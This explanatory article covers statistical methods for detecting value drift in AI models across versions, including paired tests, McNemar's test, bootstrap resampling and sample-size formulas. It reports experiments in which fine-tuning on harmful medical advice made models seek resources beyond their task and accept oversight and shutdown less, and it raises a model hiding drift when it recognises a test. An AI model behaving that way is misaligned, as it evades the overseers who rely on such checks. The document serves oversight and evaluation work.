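# Statistical Tests for Detecting Value Drift in AI Models

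## What does it mean to test whether an AI model's values have changed?

A statistical test for value drift is a procedure for deciding whether an AI model's behavior on some matter of value, such as honesty or refusing harmful requests, has changed between two versions or two dates. Evaluators need such tests because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. If a model gave the intended answer 92% of the time in March and 88% of the time in June, it may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance. Most methods for telling these cases apart are older than language models and come from experimental design and industrial quality control.

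### How a model changes under an unchanged name

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. It also depends on the instructions that precede the user's question and on the software that runs the model. Any of these can change while the model's name stays the same.

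OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several such changes. In May 2026 the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to make its answers easier to read. In June 2025 it deployed a version of o4-mini intended to improve the length of answers, then withdrew it less than a week later after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Some developers update their models far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

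Behaviour can also shift while the weights stay fixed. The provider may change the system prompt, which is the instructions it places at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the system prompt in its Claude apps, but these updates do not reach the API, so an evaluator who tests through the API would miss them. The provider may also change settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced this time for GPT-5.2 Thinking and by mistake also lowered the "Extended" setting, which it restored on February 4.

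### Why the same question gets different answers

At each step a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one different draw can lead to a series of further differences, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. When a model uses tools, a different word early on can lead to a different search or file edit.

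A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, yet on ordinary servers the same prompt can still produce different answers. In an experiment from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on its load. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order affects the rounding. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism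 in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can also alter a model's responses, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against testing at temperature 0 to remove most of the noise, unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest, because changing the temperature changes the behaviour under study. For example, a model that gives the aligned answer to a question 60% of the time at its normal setting might give it every time at temperature 0. A test at temperature 0 would then miss a drop from 60% to 55% at the normal setting.

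Testing whether a model's values have changed means comparing distributions of its answers, which show what answers it gives and how often it gives each one. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) describes this as a move from judging single answers to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?"

### From answers to values

To compare distributions of text, evaluators usually reduce each answer to a score. They pick a value dimension, which is one tendency they measure separately, and write items (questions or scenarios) that test it. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, then scores each answer. The aligned rate is the share of answers that the judge scores as consistent with the intended value.

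*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied this procedure to two small open models. One value dimension, self-interest, had 30 items testing whether a model would decline resources or access beyond what its task needed. The judge labeled each answer as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging, and only declining counted as aligned. When the judge scored the same 600 answers again, it gave 98.5% of them the same label, and most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge.

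A consistent judge can still be wrong, but Kaplan argues that its errors matter less here than in an ordinary safety evaluation, because a bias that affects both versions equally cancels out in the comparison. This is true if the bias shifts both scores by the same amount, but a judge that misses a fixed share of bad answers will still shrink the difference. Kaplan's judge of medical advice recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers would show up as a rise of about 8.

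All of this measures behaviour, meaning what a model wrote in reply to certain questions under certain settings. Concluding from a difference in behaviour that values have changed is a further inference, and Kaplan's own experiments show how it can go wrong. He fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small data set) on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice. When both models reasoned before answering, their aligned rates on self-interest differed by about 1 point, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice scored 30 points lower. An evaluator who had run only the first comparison would have correctly reported that the aligned rates barely differed, but wrongly inferred that the harmful advice had little effect on the weights. The opposite error is also possible, because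 an aligned rate can change for reasons that have little to do with values, such as a new system prompt.

For these tests, value drift therefore means a change in how a model tends to act on a value dimension, as seen in its scored answers. Comparing aligned rates cannot settle whether a language model has values in some fuller sense.

### How large a gap is ordinary?

Suppose a model gives aligned answers to 90% of questions about honesty. An evaluator asks it 200 independent questions in March and 200 more in June, and nobody changes the model in between. How far apart will the two scores be?

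The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that an endless supply of such questions would give. For yes-or-no scores, Miller gives it as the square root of $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the rate and $n$ the number of questions. Here that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points for each month. The difference between the months contains both errors. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.12^2 + 2.12^2} = 3.0$ points. In 95% of such comparisons the gap will stay within 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points. A fall from 92% to 87% is thus well within what an unchanged model produces, and a gap of more than 3 points turns up about one time in three.

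The calculation treats the 200 questions as independent draws from a large pool, so five wordings of one question do not count as five questions. If the evaluator asks the same 200 questions both times, measuring the change on each question (a paired comparison) will usually be more precise.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that evaluators look for evidence against, in this case that the model's behaviour has not changed. The effect size is the size of the change, which evaluators usually state in percentage points. If the share of aligned answers falls from 90% to 84%, the effect size is 6 points, but the same change could be reported as a 60% increase in misaligned answers.

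The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true. By convention, evaluators report a change when the p-value is at or below 0.05, a cut-off they should fix before they see the data. When nothing has changed, the test still gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. Kaplan checked this by sampling each of 40 model configurations twice and comparing the two samples. On self-interest, the samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the test reported a change in two of the 40 cases, matching the expected 5%.

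If the honesty score falls by 4 points between March and June, the p-value is about 0.2. The calculation assumes that nothing has changed, so the result does not mean there is a 20% chance that the model has not changed. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this misreading first in its list of common mistakes. Calculating the probability that the model has not changed would also require knowing how often updates of this kind change a model's honesty, and usually nobody knows that.

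A p-value of 0.2 does not show that the model stayed the same. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. With 200 questions on each occasion, the test would detect a true fall from 90% to 84% only a little over 40% of the time, and a true fall to 80% about 80% of the time. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the observed fall of 4 points, the 95% interval runs roughly from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 2. That range includes both no change and a change that most developers would want to know about.

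### A permutation test by hand

The standard error formula relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few questions or the aligned rate is close to 100%. A permutation test instead calculates its p-value by repeatedly shuffling the data.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has eight items on acceptance of oversight, meaning whether a model accepts correction or shutdown. She randomly assigns four items to the old version of the model and four to the new, and asks each item ten times.

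| Version | Aligned answers out of ten, for each item | Aligned rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 90% |
| New | 9, 7, 6, 6 | 70% |

The gap is 20 points. If the two versions behave identically, the labels "old" and "new" have no bearing on the results. Since chance alone decided which items went where, any other division of the eight results into two groups of four was just as likely. The test works through those divisions:

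1. Choose a measure of difference before looking at the data. Here it is the gap between the two aligned rates, in either direction.
2. Pool the eight results and ignore the labels.
3. List every way to divide them into two groups of four. There are 70.
4. Compute the gap for each division.
5. Find the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

| Gap between the groups (points) | Number of divisions |
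|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 25 | 2 |

Eight of the 70 divisions have a gap of 20 points or more, so the p-value is 8/70, or 0.11. With this little data, a 20-point gap is not unusual enough to report. If the old version's weakest item had scored 9 and the new version's strongest 8, the gap would have been 25 points and the p-value 2/70, or 0.03. That is the smallest p-value possible with four items per version, so an evaluator who wanted a 1% cut-off would need more items from the start.

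The evaluator has to shuffle whole items because the ten answers to one item tend to resemble each other. A test that shuffled all 80 answers separately would treat them as independent evidence. On the same data, it would give a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cut-off, and the evaluator would report a change that the evidence does not support.

Listing every division is impractical with larger samples, since forty items can be split into two groups of twenty in more than 137 billion ways. Instead, a computer shuffles the labels several thousand times and calculates the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, counting the real arrangement as one of the shuffles. The measure of difference can be almost anything calculated from two groups of answers, so the method can compare much more than rates of aligned answers.

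### Four choices in every design

An evaluator testing for value drift has to decide what to compare. She can compare the aligned rate on one named value dimension, as in both examples above, or the whole distribution of answers, which requires no judge. Either way, she needs a baseline, which can be the earlier version of the model or stored answers. She also has to decide how much data to collect, which determines the test's power, and how often to test, because the 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. A developer who ships a new version every five hours and tests each one at that rate should expect a false alarm about every four days, even if no update ever changes the model's values. Finally, the evaluator has to decide how many value dimensions to test. Each additional one adds another chance of a false alarm and, on a fixed budget, leaves fewer questions for the others, which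 lowers the power of every test.

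## How is a change in one value tested between two versions?

A targeted test checks for a change in one value dimension that the evaluator named in advance. The evaluator gives both versions the same items, takes the difference in aligned rate on each item, and computes a confidence interval for the average difference. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator reports a change.

### Comparing item by item

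Suppose she has eight items on honesty and asks each version every item 50 times.

| Item | Old version | New version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 82% | −16 |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | −12 |
| 4 | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| 6 | 58% | 40% | −18 |
| 7 | 42% | 28% | −14 |
| 8 | 20% | 18% | −2 |
| Average | 70% | 60% | −10 |

The items differ from each other far more than the versions do. If the evaluator compared only the two averages, as though each version had answered a different set of items, the variation between items would enter the standard error twice, once for each version. The standard error would then be 14.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from a fall of 41 points to a rise of 21.

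The last column is free of most of that spread, because an item that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one too. Writing $d_i$ for the difference on item $i$ and $\bar d$ for the average of the $n$ differences, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{528}{8 \times 7}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points.}$$

Eight items give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the evaluator multiplies the standard error by 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from a fall of 17 points to a fall of 3, so she can report a change that the unpaired comparison would not have detected.

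Pairing helps more when the two versions tend to score high and low on the same items. If the scores are equally spread out in both versions and have a correlation of $r$ across items, pairing removes a share $r$ of the variance (the square of the standard error). In the table, $r$ is 0.96. Miller recommends pairing even for unrelated models, since their scores on the same questions tend to correlate and the added precision requires no extra data.

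Pairing does not remove the randomness in a model's answers, but the evaluator can reduce it by asking each item several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach a p-value of 0.05. A paired comparison needs 8 points, and one that also averages many answers to each problem needs 2 to 4. In most of the benchmarks that Wang examined, the randomness of the answers added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Those benchmarks all measure correctness, but Kaplan's results below suggest the same for values.

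### Why paraphrases don't count as new items

An evaluator can turn 30 items into 180 questions by writing six paraphrases of each. If the new version has become less willing to admit one kind of mistake, it will probably do worse on all six wordings of that item. The extra wordings measure that item more precisely, but they add little information about other situations that call for honesty.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varies between samples from a mathematics benchmark that contains many variants of each problem template. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and a 95% interval that treated those 100 problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

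One remedy is a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To account for paraphrases, the evaluator resamples whole items:

1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, take all its paraphrases and all the answers from both versions.
3. Compute the average difference between the versions.
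4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

On the eight honesty items, this gives an interval from a fall of about 15 points to a fall of about 4. That is slightly narrower than the formula's interval, and too narrow for so few items. In Qiu's experiment, resampling whole templates produced intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that formulas relying on the bell curve also usually produce error bars that are much too small when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

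A small set of items is even less reliable when the behaviour being measured is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items, with 84 answers to each, to compare how two models respond when the framing of a prompt changes. For refusals, a standard formula and the bootstrap gave similar p-values, 0.050 and 0.062. For harmful answers, the formula gave 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, because a few resamples contained almost no harmful answers and their standard errors became unstable. The researchers kept 0.025 as their main result, noting that the difference was in the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. Because the two methods disagree, it is probably safer to treat that result as a reason to collect more items.

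Miller's formula for the clustered standard error can also replace the bootstrap. It accounts for the correlation between scores within each group of related questions. On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one.

### McNemar's test for yes-or-no scores

Often each version answers each item just once, and the judge scores the answer as aligned or not. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for data of this kind in 1947. Suppose two versions answer the same 200 honesty items:

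| | New version aligned | New version not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Old version aligned | 168 | 16 |
| Old version not aligned | 6 | 10 |

The aligned rate has fallen from 92% to 87%. Had the versions answered separate sets of 200 questions, a fall of this size would have been unremarkable. Here, though, the versions agree on 178 items, and those items carry no information about which version is more honest. If nothing has changed, each of the 22 disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split of 16 to 6 is from even:

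$$z = \frac{16 - 6}{\sqrt{16 + 6}} \approx 2.13.$$

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.033. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives 0.053. The mid-p value, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split, is 0.035. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports the same three values for a trial with 161 cancer patients, 22 of whom changed status, 16 in one direction and 6 in the other. The number of patients whose status stayed the same did not affect these values.

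Fagerland and colleagues compared the methods in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the exact test's actual rate averaged only 2.0%, and being this conservative reduces its power to detect real changes. The simple formula averaged 4.3% but sometimes went slightly over 5%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, and the researchers recommend it over the exact test. The evaluator should choose a method before seeing the data, since in this example the choice determines whether she reports a change.

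Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied an exact version of the test to language models. Their version is one-sided, which makes it more sensitive to declines but unable to detect improvements. They first reran an unchanged Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions and also ran it on different software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores changed, about equally in both directions, and the test detected no decline. When they stored some of the model's intermediate results at lower precision, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which the test detected easily. On a larger Llama model, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, which the test detected narrowly (p = 0.025).

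They also found a compressed model whose scores changed on 8.7% of questions although its accuracy stayed the same. McNemar's test correctly showed no decline. Because the test detects only net change, it will also not detect an update that makes a model more honest on ten items and less honest on ten others.

McNemar's test needs a single yes-or-no score per item from each version. For other scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. In a paired permutation test, the evaluator swaps the labels "old" and "new" only between an item's two scores. The first table in this section has 256 possible labelings. Twelve of them give a gap of 10 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is 12/256, or 0.047.

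### Testing a model against itself

A test can go wrong even when its formulas are correct. For example, a script may cut off one version's longer answers, or the two runs may use different settings. Evaluators can check for such problems with a same-model comparison, in which they put one unchanged model through the whole procedure twice, as though it were two versions. About 5% of the 95% intervals should then exclude zero.

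Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), explains why this works even with a biased judge. The two samples come from the same distribution, so swapping them would change nothing, and the expected difference between their scores is exactly zero. In that study, a judge rated answers on a seven-point scale. Over 220 prompts, two samples from an unchanged model differed by 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

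Kaplan added a second check using speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. When implemented correctly, speculative decoding speeds up the model without changing the distribution of its answers, so any real difference in scores must come from an error in the experiment's code. He found two such errors this way while developing the method.

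Passing a same-model comparison doesn't show that a test has the power to detect drift, since a judge that labeled every answer as aligned would pass. The comparison also doesn't show whether the evaluator has wrongly counted paraphrases as separate items. That error makes the intervals too narrow when paraphrases of the same item drift together, but in an unchanged model no item has drifted.

The two samples from the same model should also differ in every incidental way that the samples in the real comparison will. If the March and June tests will run on different servers, comparing the model with itself on one server will understate the noise. Kaplan found in his October study of value drift that the aligned rate of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

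### Kaplan's experiments with known drift

To check whether a test detects drift, researchers need models whose values they have changed on purpose. Kaplan made such models from Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Both are open models. He trained copies of each on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The questions and the amount of training were the same for every copy, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across the copies.

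He then tested three value dimensions. Self-interest and acceptance of oversight had 30 items each, with six paraphrases per item. Refusal of harmful requests had 35 single questions from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Every model answered every question twice, and he computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole items 10,000 times.

The baseline was the copy trained only on correct advice, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of further training. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these two comparisons in advance, but they suggest that developers checking whether an update is safe should also compare it with the version users have now.

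#### False alarms, noise and minimum detectable drift

The same-model comparisons produced three false alarms in 120, where chance would produce about six. There were two in 40 for self-interest, one in 40 for oversight and none in 40 for harmful requests.

Kaplan also broke down the noise in six comparisons on self-interest. The judge's inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest, at most 25%, came from some items drifting more than others. Adding items would therefore improve precision a good deal, while a more consistent judge would help little.

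The correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance by between 0.9 and 3.0. It had no effect in the comparison with the smallest drift and the greatest effect in the comparison with the largest. This makes sense because pairing has already removed each item's difficulty, but paraphrases of the same item still share its amount of drift.

The next table gives the minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time.

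| Comparison | Self-interest (points) | Oversight (points) | Harmful requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful vs. correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful vs. correct examples in the prompt | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice vs. original model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful vs. correct advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
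| Llama: correct advice vs. original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama: prudent financial advice vs. correct medical advice | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

A test using the same 30 items can detect a drift of 3 points in one model and miss a drift of 10 in another, because drift is harder to detect when a model's answers vary more. With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little. They vary more with reasoning off, when the rate is about 85%, and Llama's vary most, at about 63%. The 35 harmful requests are too few to detect anything but large changes. With reasoning on, Qwen refused 87% of them before further training and 79% after training on correct advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

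#### Drift at each harmful share

The following table shows the drift in percentage points relative to the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share | Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest, Llama | Oversight, Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | −1.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | −2.8 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | −10.1 |
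| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | −19.7 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | −17.2 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan could not detect any drift on self-interest at harmful shares up to 75%, including 1%, 5% and 7.5%. For the 75% copy, the 95% interval ran from −3.2 to +1.4 points with reasoning on and from −39.7 to −21.2 points with reasoning off. At 25% with reasoning off, the score fell by 4.7 points, which was less than the test could reliably detect. Answers to new medical questions followed the same pattern, with the 75% copy giving harmful advice on 42% of them with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on.

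In a separate experiment, Kaplan capped how many tokens the 75% copy could spend on reasoning. Even a little reasoning hid most of the drift, which was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens. When he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, the drift was about 15 points, so some of the effect may come simply from having a reasoning phase. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases, so the model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions.

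Kaplan offers three possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. The third possibility is that reasoning pushes every copy's score towards the top of the scale, where scores can't differ much, but he argues that this cannot account for a gap as large as 30 points.

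Measurements of the model's internal activity support the view that the 75% copy had changed. Kaplan measured how far this activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, and the shift was 71% as large as in the 100% copy. However, training on correct advice moved this measure about twice as far as training on harmful answers then did, so the measure can show that a model has changed, but it can't show that the change is harmful without a suitable baseline.

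#### A stable average over seven dimensions

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run that covered seven value dimensions with 47 items. The run compared the original Qwen with copies trained on only correct or only harmful advice, all with reasoning on. The overall aligned rate of the copy trained on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so a test on the overall score would not have detected a change. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, although the fall in oversight was borderline. The overall score hid both falls because it averaged them with dimensions that barely changed.

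Picking the dimensions with the largest falls tends to exaggerate the effect, because some of those falls are large partly by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new items for both dimensions and tested again. The fall on self-interest was now 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. On oversight, with reasoning on, the aligned rate fell by less than 3 points, and Kaplan calls the result only suggestive.

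#### How far the results reach

The experiments cover two small models and three value dimensions, all in a chat format. Kaplan caused the drift himself by training the models on harmful advice, and he did not test closed models or ordinary provider updates. Training on risky financial advice had a similar effect on Llama, where self-interest fell by 41 points. On Qwen with reasoning enabled, self-interest fell by 6 points, and that result disappeared when he excluded replies that took no position on the question. The main results on medical advice remained after the same exclusion.

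The results for most harmful shares also come from a single training run. Kaplan repeated the training from a different random starting point at 75% and 100% on Qwen and at 100% on Llama, and the results agreed within their intervals. With reasoning on, the comparisons across harmful shares used different servers, and their intervals leave out the variation of up to 3 points between servers. That variation is small compared with the 12-point fall at 100%, but it means the data can't rule out a drift of a few points at 75%.

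Missing answers are another weakness. With reasoning on, the trained copies often used up their token limit before they answered. This happened at least once on 30% of the questions for the copy trained on correct advice and on 40% for the copy trained on fully harmful advice, but almost never for the original model. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. His later experiment suggests that drift was greater when the reasoning was longest, so discarding these attempts probably made the drift look smaller.

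Finally, two AI judges rated the questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Among the 30 self-interest items, answers drifted as much on those that looked most like tests as on the others. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but not about a model that recognizes the test and hides its drift on purpose, which Kaplan did not study.

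## How many questions and answers are needed to detect a drift of a given size?

Kaplan's 30 items could detect a drift of about 3 points in one model, but only much larger drifts in others. An evaluator can calculate such limits before collecting data. The number of items she needs depends on how small a drift she wants to detect, how often she can accept a false alarm or a missed drift, and how noisy the answers are.

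### The sample-size formula

Miller divides the noise in a paired comparison into variance components. The true change on an item is the change between versions that an evaluator would measure by asking that item infinitely often. It differs from item to item because an update affects some items more than others, and its variance across items is the item-difference variance, $\omega^2$.

In practice she gets only $K$ answers to each item from each version, and each answer is partly random. For an item with aligned rate $p$, a single answer has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of this over all items is the answer variance, $\sigma^2$, and averaging $K$ answers divides it by $K$. For versions A and B, the total variance per item is

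$$v = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B},$$

and with $n$ items the standard error of the measured drift is $\sqrt{v/n}$.

A test with a 5% false alarm rate reports a change when the measured drift is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift is $\delta$, the measurements scatter around $\delta$. For 80% of them to pass the cut-off, $\delta$ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The drift must therefore equal $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives Miller's formula:

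$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,v}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, set by the false alarm rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84, set by the power. Raising the power to 90% takes 34% more items. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1%, as an evaluator might when testing several values at once, takes 49% more. Because the formula divides by the square of the drift, detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many items.

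If the number of items is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable drift:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}.$$

Miller applies this to 198 questions with $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model. Increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points (13.3 and 7.6 without intermediate rounding). Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. The value of 1/9 seems to be a slip, because Miller assumes that the true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which gives $\omega^2 = 1/12$. The minimum detectable difference is then 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 with ten. With either value, ten answers per question nearly halve the minimum detectable difference.

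### A worked case: a 3-point drift

Suppose a model gives aligned answers to about 90% of questions about honesty, and its developer wants to detect a drift of 3 points. A single yes-or-no score then has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Say that 0.06 of this is answer variance and the other 0.03 comes from some items being harder than others. If the items' true aligned rates have a correlation of 2/3 between the versions, the item-difference variance is $2 \times 0.03 \times (1 - 2/3) = 0.02$. With one answer per item from each version, 5% false alarms and 80% power,

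$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.02 + 0.06 + 0.06)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}221.$$

| Answers per item from each version | Items needed | Answers from both versions together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,221 | 2,442 |
| 2 | 698 | 2,792 |
| 5 | 384 | 3,840 |
| 10 | 280 | 5,600 |
| 20 | 227 | 9,080 |
| Unlimited | 175 | Unlimited |

The first few repeats reduce the number of items needed the most. Going from one answer to five removes 837 items and requires about 1,400 extra answers, while going from five to twenty removes only 157 items and requires more than 5,000. The number of items never falls below 175, because repeats do not reduce the item-difference variance.

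An item-difference variance of 0.02 means the drift on individual items has a standard deviation of 14 points. An update could produce this by lowering the aligned rate by 70 points on about one item in 23 and leaving the others unchanged. If the update instead lowered the rate by 3 points on every item, the item-difference variance would be zero. The developer would then need 1,047 answers from each version, and it wouldn't matter whether they came from 1,047 items or from 50 items asked 21 times each.

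### When to write new items and when to repeat old ones

For a given number of answers, new items are always at least as good as repeats, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Repeats pay off when a new item costs much more than another answer. If an item costs $c_\text{item}$ to write and an answer costs $c_\text{answer}$ to generate and judge, and the answer variance is the same for both versions, the cheapest number of answers per item is

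$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\omega^2} \times \frac{c_\text{item}}{c_\text{answer}}}.$$

In the worked case, $\sigma^2/\omega^2$ is 3. If each item costs \$5 and each answer costs 5 cents, about 17 answers per item is best. One answer per item would cost about \$6,200 in total, compared with \$1,600 for twenty. But if each answer is a long task with tools that costs \$5 to run, two answers per item is best, for a total of about \$17,500, and twenty would cost more than \$46,000.

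Wang found that answer noise is larger than the noise from the choice of questions in most paired comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. One of Wang's examples resembles a drift test because it compares two models trained from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the standard error from the randomness of the answers was about six times that from the choice of problems. Averaging 36 answers per problem would therefore allow a test to detect differences about a quarter as large as with one answer per problem.

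*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion because it estimates each model's accuracy, not the difference between two models. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget first on new questions and then on new prompt wordings. Without pairing, the difficulty of the questions stays in the error, and on MMLU differences between questions made up 80% of the variance. An evaluator who applies this result to a paired drift test would probably use too few repeats.

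The balance between answer noise and item noise also depends on temperature. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, with about the same total. Lowering the temperature therefore mostly converts answer noise into item noise, which repeats can't remove. In an extreme example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions and its chance of being correct is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so each question scores 0 or 1 and the variance triples to 1/4.

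### A change on these items or a change in the value?

Some evaluators measure only how much scores vary when they rerun the same items, which leaves out the item-difference variance. Messing reanalysed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which covers 89 tasks and computes its intervals this way. The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model, the intervals no longer separated any of the pairs.

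*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the questions are only a sample of that population.

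The same distinction applies to drift. A model that hasn't changed has the same aligned rate on each item as before, so its item-difference variance is zero. A test that ignores this variance therefore keeps its false alarm rate when used to detect whether the model has changed at all, but it can't show how much honesty has changed in general. In the worked case, asking 50 items 21 times each would detect an average fall of 3 points on those items. But the items drift by such different amounts that their average change would typically differ by 2 points from the average change over all honesty questions.

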